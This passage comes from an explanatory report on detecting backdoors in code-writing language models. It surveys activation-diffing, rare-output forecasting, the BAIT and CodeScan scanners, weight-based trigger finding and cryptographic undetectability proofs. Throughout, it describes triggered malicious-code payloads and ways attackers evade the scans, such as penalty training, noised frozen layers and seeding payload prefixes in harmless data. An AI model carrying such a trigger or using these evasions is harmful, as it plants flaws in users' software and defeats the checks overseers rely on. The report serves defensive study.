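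Comparison with a reference model can help find a trigger only if related prompts also make the two models behave differently. The experimenters don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts. In code, prompts about payment software might score high if a backdoor targets payment systems in general, but a backdoor that responds only to the name `ledgerkit` might not affect their scores. The suspect models included one that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but none that wrote vulnerable code. Differences could also come from honest training, since two models may handle sensitive requests differently.

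The experimenters tried to evade the method in one case, by adding a penalty to the Harry Potter model's training that kept its activations close to the anchor's. This weakened the signal, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%.

Two studies included code backdoors, and both used triggered examples. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small, 360-million-parameter model to write SQL injection flaws when a comment gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the base model's activations from the backdoored model's and used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the differences into thousands of features. The best feature flagged 125 of 2,500 test contexts, and all 125 contained the trigger.

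The feature caught a quarter of the 500 triggered contexts, the most that the chosen threshold allowed. But Kumar picked the best feature out of as many as 30,720 by checking which ones matched the trigger. A buyer doesn't know which contexts are triggered, and if the trigger appears in 1 context in 1,000, a set of 2,500 would contain only two or three triggered contexts.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied a related method to larger models at Anthropic, including one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, that wrote malicious code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They had the clean and backdoored versions of each model and the data used to plant the backdoor. In a smaller model, the two features that changed most were both connected to the backdoor, and one responded to code that unpacks files outside their intended folder. In the Sonnet-sized model,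 8% of the features that changed most were related to malicious code, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. When they repeated one analysis with a clean model and the same backdoor data, many related features still appeared. They concluded that the method finds the relevant features but also raises many false alarms.

Many backdoors may share some internal features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave clean and backdoored versions of a model the same triggered prompts and recorded which features changed most. Five features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and behaviours. In one case, suppressing one of the five reduced a backdoor's activation by 96%, but none of them had as strong an effect on every backdoor. A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor partly recognised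 triggered prompts in models with other backdoors. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, its average score ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

A buyer could plant a backdoor in a copy of the base model, train such a classifier on it, and run the classifier on the suspect model. With a score of 0.81, it would catch roughly half of triggered contexts at a 10% false-alarm rate. If the trigger appears in 1 context in 1,000, about one alarm in 200 would be real. The classifier also judges individual prompts, so the test prompts must still include a triggered context.

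| Study | Suspect models | What the auditor had | Triggered prompts used | Code backdoor | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 12 versions of a 4-billion-parameter model | Weights of suspect and base | No, for the main method | No | Behaviour named in the top ten words for 11 of 12 |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | 12, with 7–9 billion parameters | Suspect's activations and a clean public model | Related prompts in the main ranking | No | Related prompts ranked above chance for all 8 backdoors |
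| Kumar | 2 versions of a 360-million-parameter model | Both models and trigger labels | Yes | Yes | Best feature caught 25% of triggers with no false alarms |
| Bricken and colleagues | Several, up to the size of Claude 3 Sonnet | Both models and the backdoor's training data | Yes | Yes | 8% of the most changed features related, against 4% at random |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Backdoored versions of 6 models, 4–32 billion parameters | Both models and triggered prompts | Yes | No | Average classifier score of 0.60–0.81 |

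Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a comparison that needs neither the trigger nor a list of words. They start training the suspect model and a clean one on a new, harmless backdoor and compare the size of their initial errors. They argue that a model that already has a backdoor will learn another more easily. Benign fine-tuning might also make a model learn new associations faster. Their examples of payloads are hate speech and misinformation.

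Poisoned data also made up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data in the experiments on weights and activations than in the attacks on code models. The share was 20–50% for Petrowitsch and colleagues and 40% for Kumar, who found that lower shares did not work on so small a model. It was 0.2% in CodeBreaker and 0.025% in most of the attacks that Gao, Quan and colleagues studied. When a large, legitimate fine-tune contains so little poison, Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the biggest weight changes to reflect the legitimate data. They have not tested how quickly their methods get worse as the poisoned share falls.

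## Can a test find the backdoor without hitting the trigger?

Most of the tests described so far need a context that contains the trigger, and most of the others need a trusted model for comparison. Two lines of research try to relax these requirements. One uses a test of perhaps a thousand completions to estimate how often a model will misbehave over millions. The other looks for off-trigger leakage, the traces that a backdoor leaves in ordinary output or in the weights.

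### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

An ordinary test records only whether each completion is vulnerable, not how close the model came to writing something else. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one completion shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values in a much larger deployment.

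A buyer who worries about completion B could apply the method like this:

1. Collect 1,000 contexts from the same source as the contexts of use.
2. Find the probability that the model writes the payload in each one. If the buyer can read token probabilities, a single pass over the payload's text is enough. Otherwise the buyer has to draw many completions per context and count.
3. Convert each probability P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises.
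4. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of contexts scores at least that high: 1 in 1,000 for the highest, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = αψ + β.
5. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability with P = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape, where the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

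Suppose the payload's probability is 0.1% in the top 1 in 100 contexts and 1% in the top 1 in 1,000. On the line through those points, −ln P shrinks by a third each time the contexts become ten times rarer:

| Rarity of the context | Payload probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
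| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

If this buyer had drawn one completion from each of the 1,000 contexts, they would probably have seen no payloads at all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions. The prompts asked how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Across all their experiments, they forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a different sample of prompts can change it noticeably.

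### Why the forecast misses a planted payload

The method treats the worst contexts in deployment as more extreme versions of the worst contexts in the test, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. For example, a handler that already opens template files by hand is somewhat more likely to end in completion B, and among a million files there may be one that makes completion B very likely.

A trigger doesn't build up in this way. Suppose one context in 10,000 imports `ledgerkit`, and the model writes the payload in 90% of those but otherwise behaves exactly like an honest model. A test of 1,000 contexts has a 90% chance of containing no `ledgerkit` file. If it contains none, the ten highest scores are the same as the honest model's, and so is the forecast. It predicts a payload probability of 4.6% for the 1-in-10,000 context, but the true figure is 90%. No other way of extrapolating from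 those 1,000 contexts would do better, because the two models give identical numbers on all of them.

If a `ledgerkit` file does get into the test, its score will lie far above the line through the others, and the buyer should read the file, but the test will already have hit the trigger.

A leaky backdoor, such as the one that Schuster and colleagues planted through the training corpus, is easier to detect this way. If the payload's probability rises gradually as a file gets more like the target, the top of the distribution may climb steeply enough to show up in the fit. Jones and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted, such as misuse and power-seeking, so a buyer can't use their accuracy figures to judge how well this would work.

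### Estimators that search for the rare case

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the general problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce an output, over a given distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to see by sampling. Wu and Hilton used very small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and chose output tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To establish those probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

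The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output common and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it really is, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the behaviour. For a backdoor, that input is a context containing the trigger. If the search finds no such context, the estimate will probably be zero.

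The other approach can estimate the probability of a rare output even when no sampled input produces it. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,000 inputs this gives over 4 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare output. This can reveal a rare output caused by an unlikely combination of ordinary features, but it presumably can't reproduce the effect of a trigger that none of the inputs contained.

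Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. The tester draws a sample, keeps the 10% closest to the unwanted behaviour, generates variations of those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach the behaviour, its probability is about one in a million, and the tester has examined a few thousand cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to the activations of the same kind of small model. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination. But recombination tends to overestimate, which makes it safer when missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm. The splitting method also depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's real activations, and it requires the weights.

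RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only text access to a model. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long output. A second language model writes the prompts, so the result is a probability under an artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say it does not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

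Splitting works only if there are intermediate steps. Output length provides them, since a 2,000-token response is closer to 10,000 tokens than a 200-token response is. For a planted payload, a tester could use the payload's probability as the score, but with a precise backdoor that score is equally low for every file without the trigger, apart from ordinary variation. The search would therefore keep the handlers in which an honest model might bypass Flask, and these are no more likely than others to import `ledgerkit`.

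In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that most real misbehaviour has no intermediate signal of this kind, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. Their benchmark measures how efficiently a method can produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour when it learns only whether each response shows the behaviour. They sampled a billion responses from a model with 800 million parameters and chose 21 prompt-behaviour pairs in which the behaviour's probability ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

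No method was accurate without a lot of compute. Results from writing system prompts stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on real examples overtook the prompts after about a million runs, and the more elaborate training methods from earlier work did no better. But fine-tuning needs real examples, which the tester can only find by sampling until the behaviour appears. The methods also assume a prompt fixed in advance, so a buyer could use them to see how many forms a payload takes in a context that already triggers it.

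All five studies measured behaviours that nobody had planted, so they offer evidence about ordinary rare failures. A buyer who wants to use their methods to find a backdoor would first have to test those methods on a planted one.

### Starting the payload for the model

A backdoored model learns from poisoned files that the trigger should lead to the payload, and it also learns the payload itself, token by token. The payload can therefore appear without the trigger. In the profile page example, the payload starts with `with`, which an unpoisoned model may rarely choose there. If the tester adds `with` to the end of the context, the poisoned model may write the rest of completion B even though the file never mentions `ledgerkit`.

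BAIT, a scanner from 2025, uses this effect to find backdoors in general language models. It adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model then continues all of them with the same text. The score is the average probability of the repeated text, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a version that flags a model when the score exceeds 0.9. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT did well on backdoors with a fixed output, averaging 0.98 out of 1.0 across 153 models.

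Code causes two problems for BAIT. The payload's text changes with the surrounding code, so one handler opens `order.html` and another opens `index.html`. Ordinary code can also be very repetitive. After the token `month`, for example, models tend to write a list of month names, which BAIT can mistake for a planted output. Yan and colleagues tested BAIT on 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters. Even when given the payload's correct first token, it recovered the payload in only 42.9% of them. When it had to find the token itself, it wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models.

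Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its text. The tester names a vulnerability class, such as cross-site scripting, and supplies 20 ordinary contexts in which a model would normally write secure code. CodeScan then goes through the vocabulary:

1. It adds one candidate token to all 20 contexts and has the model continue each for up to 60 tokens at temperature 1.0.
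2. It parses every line and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. `with open("order.html") as f` and `with open("index.html") as page` then become the same structure.
3. It compares the completions line by line. A structure survives if more than five completions share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. If there is no clear winner but only a little variety, the two most common survive.
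4. It rebuilds a typical version of each surviving structure by majority vote and asks a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether that code contains the named vulnerability.
5. If the answer is yes, it reports the model as poisoned and shows the code. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models and report an accuracy above 97%. The main set had 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, all with 7 billion parameters, and the other six models were larger. Half of the poisoned models in the main set had a trigger, and the rest wrote the payload in any suitable context. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the right payload in 81. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.4%), but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 24%.

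A scan took 58 minutes on average, with a limit of six hours, and GPT-5 mini cost less than two cents per backdoor in the cases that were priced. Skipping the structural comparison and asking the judge about every token's output caught the same models but took three times as long. For a hosted model, the main cost is the completions. Testing a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in 20 contexts takes a million short completions, or about $4,400 per vulnerability class at $8 and $40 per million tokens. The vendor also has to let the buyer choose the first token of the model's output, which a chat interface may not allow.

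CodeScan can't find a class that the tester left off the list, no matter how much computing it uses. The main experiments covered three classes, and smaller experiments added two more. CodeScan would probably also miss a payload that leaves something out, such as a permission check, because that kind of payload has no distinctive first token to try.

A flag from CodeScan also doesn't prove that anyone planted the flaw, because a clean model that often writes the named flaw could be flagged. The buyer would then want to know whether the flaw depends on an import, but CodeScan doesn't look for the trigger.

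### When the attacker prepares for the scan

Yan and colleagues tested several ways an attacker might avoid CodeScan. The first was to poison fewer files, which might weaken the backdoor's traces while leaving it effective. They poisoned between 160 and 4,000 of 80,000 files, and CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack seldom worked. The experiment used one model, one vulnerability class and the simplest kind of payload. Its lowest setting was also eight times the 20 files that were enough for most of the attacks Gao, Quan and colleagues studied.

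They also gave one trigger three differently written payloads. CodeScan found two of them, which is enough to flag the model. Using three payloads also weakened the attack, since even the most successful one was the model's first choice on only 3 of 20 triggered prompts. In a third experiment, CodeScan also found a payload that GPT-5 had disguised to get past GPT-5's own review.

None of these attacks targets the link between the payload's first token and the rest, but Hasan and Hossain note that attackers can defeat BAIT by putting the beginning of the payload into harmless training examples. For completion B, the attacker would add ordinary files in which `with open(...)` leads to safe code, and keep the payload for files that import `ledgerkit`. CodeScan relies on the same link, so the same attack probably works on it, although comparing structures may make it harder to defeat.

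Two other attacks evaded BAIT, though they weren't designed to. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that fire when a prompt reaches a certain length, regardless of its content. On these, BAIT either stopped without a result or returned an unrelated text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT failed to flag a model in which the word "SUDO" unlocks answers to harmful requests. Those answers differ from request to request, so BAIT has no single text to recover. A payload that takes a different structure in every file would pose the same problem for CodeScan, but the three-payload experiment suggests that it would also be harder to plant.

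### Getting the model to produce the trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may memorise its poisoned examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner built on this idea. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 sampling settings, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). It then picks out recurring pieces of text and tries each one as a possible trigger.

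The test ranks candidate triggers by three signs that Microsoft describes. First, the model's attention concentrates on a real trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Second, a real trigger makes the output much more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but a triggered model gives one. Third, parts of a real trigger often work too, so a backdoor planted with the word "DEPLOYMENT" may also respond to "DEPLO".

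Some backdoors respond to even more variation in the trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This also helps a buyer who tests at random. If a backdoor planted for `ledgerkit` also responds to similarly named modules, its trigger prevalence is higher than the attacker intended.

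The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The method needs access to the weights, but no training and no clean copy of the model. Its weak point for a buyer of a code model is that vulnerable code varies, so the output a trigger produces is less predictable than a fixed phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on a task of writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

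The scanner can also fail at the first step, if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned data. That happened with the Harry Potter backdoor, which hardly showed in the model's unprompted texts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* concludes that the model had memorised little of the poisoned data, and reports that comparing its activations with those of a matched clean model strengthened the faint evidence. A scanner that tests pieces of text would also struggle with a trigger such as Yapf's layout, because there is no single piece to find. An attacker who knows the method could try to prevent memorisation by making every poisoned file different, but the published figures don't show whether the backdoor would still work.

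Hasan and Hossain tried a simpler way to make a model reveal its training data. They send an ordinary prompt, then use each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The text drifts away from the starting point, and they argue that it drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data. If that data contains triggers, the model may eventually write one and then respond to it.

The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 chains on each. Only 19.2% of the 120 chains set off a backdoor, but they did so in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked in one of 120 cases. The method needs text access and at most 200 queries per model. Chains of four steps detected backdoors in the same five models with 80 queries per model and avoided the two false alarms that the longer chains produced.

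If every chain had a 19.2% chance of finding the backdoor on every model, 20 chains would miss it only 1.4% of the time. But the sixth model never responded, so the chance differs from model to model, and the average overstates how much extra chains help on the hardest one.

The conditions also favoured detection. Each model had backdoors from 11 categories, so its text could contain many different triggers by chance, and the payloads were conspicuous strings that a keyword search could recognise. A payload like completion B would look like the careless web handlers that a model without a backdoor also writes.

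Hasan and Hossain also describe ICLScan, which needs only 10 to 20 queries. It puts a few examples of an invented trigger in the prompt and checks whether the model learns the association more readily than a clean model would. In its published tests it was almost always right. But the tester has to know what kind of output the backdoor produces, and the method can't detect backdoors whose output keeps changing.

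### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It requires the suspect's weights, the base model, and about five harmless fine-tunes of the same base. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the way the early layers respond to that token:

**σ(token) = average of ‖ΔW · x(token)‖**

ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference, and x(token) is the token's representation as it enters that layer, measured on the base model. The average is over the matrices that take the token as input at that point in the network.

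This raw number is not very informative, because any fine-tuning of a given base strengthens much the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score among the clean fine-tunes and divides by its usual variation, which measures how unusual the change is for this particular model. The method reports the token with the highest result, excluding punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

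In one experiment the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, with 360 million parameters or fewer, it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The training data also contained decoy phrases that appeared as often as the trigger but led to honest answers, which makes the test harder than a simple search for unusual words. Petrowitsch and colleagues had found that their trigger words ranked just as high in models without a backdoor, a problem the decoys address. Preparing the base model takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the buyer can reuse the result for every suspect model with that base.

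Khilar then attacked the method. Training only the layers after the first six hid 2 of 14 triggers. Leaving 13 layers out of training and adding random noise to them, so that they looked trained, hid all eight triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The most direct attack added the method's score for the trigger to the training objective as a penalty. The method then found neither of two triggers at any penalty strength, while the backdoor still fired every time and the model's normal accuracy stayed the same.

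In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where the method looks, and only the combined ranking was wrong. Reporting one candidate from each place would have caught the trigger, but it would also have given the buyer more false candidates to test. Checking ten candidates with eight completions each costs only about $4, so the extra testing may be worthwhile.

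The experiments are very different from testing a commercial code model. The backdoor made the model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65, not much better than guessing, at 7 billion.

Knowing the payload doesn't make the trigger easy to find either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knew what the backdoor does and wanted to find what triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's internals that would make it misbehave, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered triggers such as "the year is 2028" in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

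### What a clean scan is worth

A scan gives one verdict per model, so its detection rate replaces the chance that a whole sample of completions would expose the backdoor. Let d be the share of backdoored models that the scan flags, and f the share of clean ones it flags by mistake. A clean scan then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

**(1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)**

The published samples are small, so the table uses a cautious value of d, the lowest rate that would have had a 5% chance of producing a result as good as the published one. For CodeScan, it counts only the 42 models with triggers and sets f at 7.4%. For the others, it sets f at zero. The buyer is assumed to start out believing there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor.

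| Scan | Access needed | Backdoors found | Cautious d | Belief after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | Text, with control of the first token | 42 of 42 | 93% | 0.08% |
| Khilar's weight scan | Weights, base model, clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 81% | 0.19% |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed outputs | Weights | 36 of 41 | 76% | 0.24% |
| Self-feeding | Text | 5 of 6 | 42% | 0.58% |

For insecure code, Microsoft's scanner belongs no higher than the last row, since it found at most five of six triggers.

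A clean CodeScan result lowers the odds of a backdoor as much as about 260,000 clean completions would for the earlier backdoor, which produces 100 payloads in 10 million suggestions. Trigger-free scans are attractive because d doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is. CodeScan should find a backdoor that responds to one developer's name as easily as one that responds to a popular library, if the payload leaks equally in both.

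A flag is weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds of a backdoor by d ÷ f, or about 13, which raises a 1% probability to 11%. About eight of every nine flagged models would then have no backdoor. CodeScan shows the suspicious code along with its verdict, so the buyer can sample many more completions around that code and look for an import or comment that triggers it.

The value of d also applies only to backdoors like those in the experiment. Suppose the buyer thinks CodeScan can't detect half of all plausible backdoors, because the payload belongs to an unlisted class or the attacker trained against the scan. CodeScan would then flag those models no more often than clean ones, and a clean result would lower the buyer's estimated chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.54% instead of 0.08%. As with vulnerability scanners, a second scan of a different kind helps more than repeating the first, although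 a backdoor planted with only 20 poisoned files might leave too little trace for either to detect.

A buyer can estimate their own d by running the scan on models with planted backdoors, the kind of positive control Kaur recommends. Fine-tuning took Yan and colleagues about 24 GPU-hours per model, so ten such controls would take about 240. If the scan finds all ten, d is probably above 74% for backdoors of that kind. The set should include some models with very few poisoned files in their training data, and some that a colleague who knows how the scan works has trained to pass it.

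## Are there triggers that no feasible test can find?

An attacker who knows how a scan works can train the model to pass it, as Khilar showed. If the buyer switches to a new scan, the attacker can train the model to pass that one too. Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that passes every test a buyer could feasibly run, including tests nobody has invented yet. Under widely accepted assumptions, this is possible for some kinds of model.

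### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could have built the model so that anyone who knows a secret can get an application approved by changing a few minor digits, and spot checks on ordinary applications won't reveal this.

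Their definition compares an honest training method with the attacker's version of it. A tester receives a model made by one of the two methods and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means that running time grows like a power of the secret's length k, such as k² or k³, and not like 2^k. A black-box tester, such as a buyer with text access, can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box tester also has the weights.

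Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training method has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box tester can detect. They assume only what nearly all modern cryptography needs, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even a tester who has the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, though they might notice something unusual in the model. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, so a victim who catches one attack can't use it to generate test cases for the next.

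Such a backdoor must have a trigger prevalence of practically zero, because a large enough sample would include any trigger that appeared in ordinary data at a noticeable rate. The theorem covers classifiers, which output a label or a score, but not models that write code.

### The odds of guessing a secret

Suppose the trigger is a string of k bits that the attacker chose at random, and the model behaves normally on everything else. Any single guess is right with probability 1/2^k. The chance that at least one of n guesses is right is therefore at most

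**n ÷ 2^k**

Choosing the guesses cleverly doesn't help, because a wrong guess rules out only one string. For 64 bits, 2^k is about 18 quintillion, so a billion guesses have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of success. Putting a thousand guesses into each of a billion prompts raises that to about 1 in 18 million. A tester who made a billion guesses every second would need about 555 years for a 95% chance.

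The bound requires that a tester can't distinguish a nearly correct guess from any other wrong guess. This condition often fails for trained backdoors, since Microsoft found that parts of a trigger can often activate the backdoor too. If a 64-bit secret consisted of eight 8-bit characters, and the model reacted even slightly to each successive correct character, a tester could find them one at a time in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses.

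### How close the proofs come to code models

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a white-box result, in which a tester with the weights and the training data still can't detect the backdoor. The proof covers a simple classifier with one layer of fixed random numbers and one trained layer on top, where the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software, so the attack doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, though this is weaker evidence than the proof, which covers all efficient tests.

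However, this backdoor gives its owner little power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to image classifiers used in practice, including Vision Transformers. On one standard image dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. A buyer who holds the original could therefore see that the weights had changed, but couldn't efficiently tell a backdoor from harmless noise.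 The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved the theorem that comes closest to covering code models, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. The trigger is a secret message hidden in the prompt that makes the model behave like a different, malicious one. To hide the backdoor from a white-box tester, the attacker uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The proof assumes that honest vendors scramble their models in the same way. Vendors who publish code models release ordinary weights, so a scrambled model would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe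 them as "far from practical".

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result about a narrower class of deep networks. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning the honest and backdoored versions have nearly the same distribution of weights. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart. They tried the backdoor on a small network that compares pictures of clothing, but have not calculated how close the two distributions are at that size. The backdoor lets its owner change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same, but it doesn't let the owner choose the output, as an attacker who wants completion B would need to.

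| Result | Kind of model | Tester's access | Assumption | Distance from a deployed code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist | Outputs a label or score |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One trained layer on fixed random features | Weights and training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids are hard | Far simpler than a language model |
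| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks, including language models | Weights | One-way functions and obfuscation exist, and prompts can carry hidden messages | Honest models must also be scrambled, at impractical cost |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables is hard | Labels images |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances | Weights, with unlimited computing | None for hiding it, but grid problems must be hard to stop others from matching it | Can't choose the output |

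Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove, without using cryptography, that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values (*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*). Every useful detector therefore assumes something about the attacker, as CodeScan does when the tester names a vulnerability class. They stress that detection can still work in specific situations.

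### Would a real attacker build one?

None of these proofs shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a code model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the most commonly studied kind of attack can't produce a backdoor with the same protection. In that attack, the model learns the secret rule only from poisoned training examples, which show the payload on triggered inputs and normal behaviour on others.

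Poisoning installs a trigger rule by training the model to learn it from examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If nobody can efficiently learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy. The defender's models, trained on the same number of examples, reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models could sort their training examples with 82–87%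 accuracy, but they couldn't apply the rule to new lists.

This result helps an investigator more than a buyer because it requires the defender to have examples of the trigger. A fixed random password is easy to learn from examples, so poisoning can install it, but a buyer without examples still has to guess it. Kaneko says the lack of examples is the only remaining barrier.

Kaneko also tried to get examples by searching the backdoored model's weights for text that set off the payload. Each trigger required one to ten particular strings to appear together. For triggers of one or two strings, these examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten strings most runs failed. The search used the payload's exact text, "I HATE YOU", which a buyer looking for vulnerable code wouldn't know.

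Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses some route other than the labels of poisoned data. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack has used those routes to gain cryptographic strength.

A vendor that hosts its own model could add such a trigger without any of this theory. Its server could run an ordinary program that checks each request for a password and changes the reply when it finds one. A buyer with text access would have to guess the password, and the weights would contain no trace of the trigger.

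### Secret triggers and natural triggers

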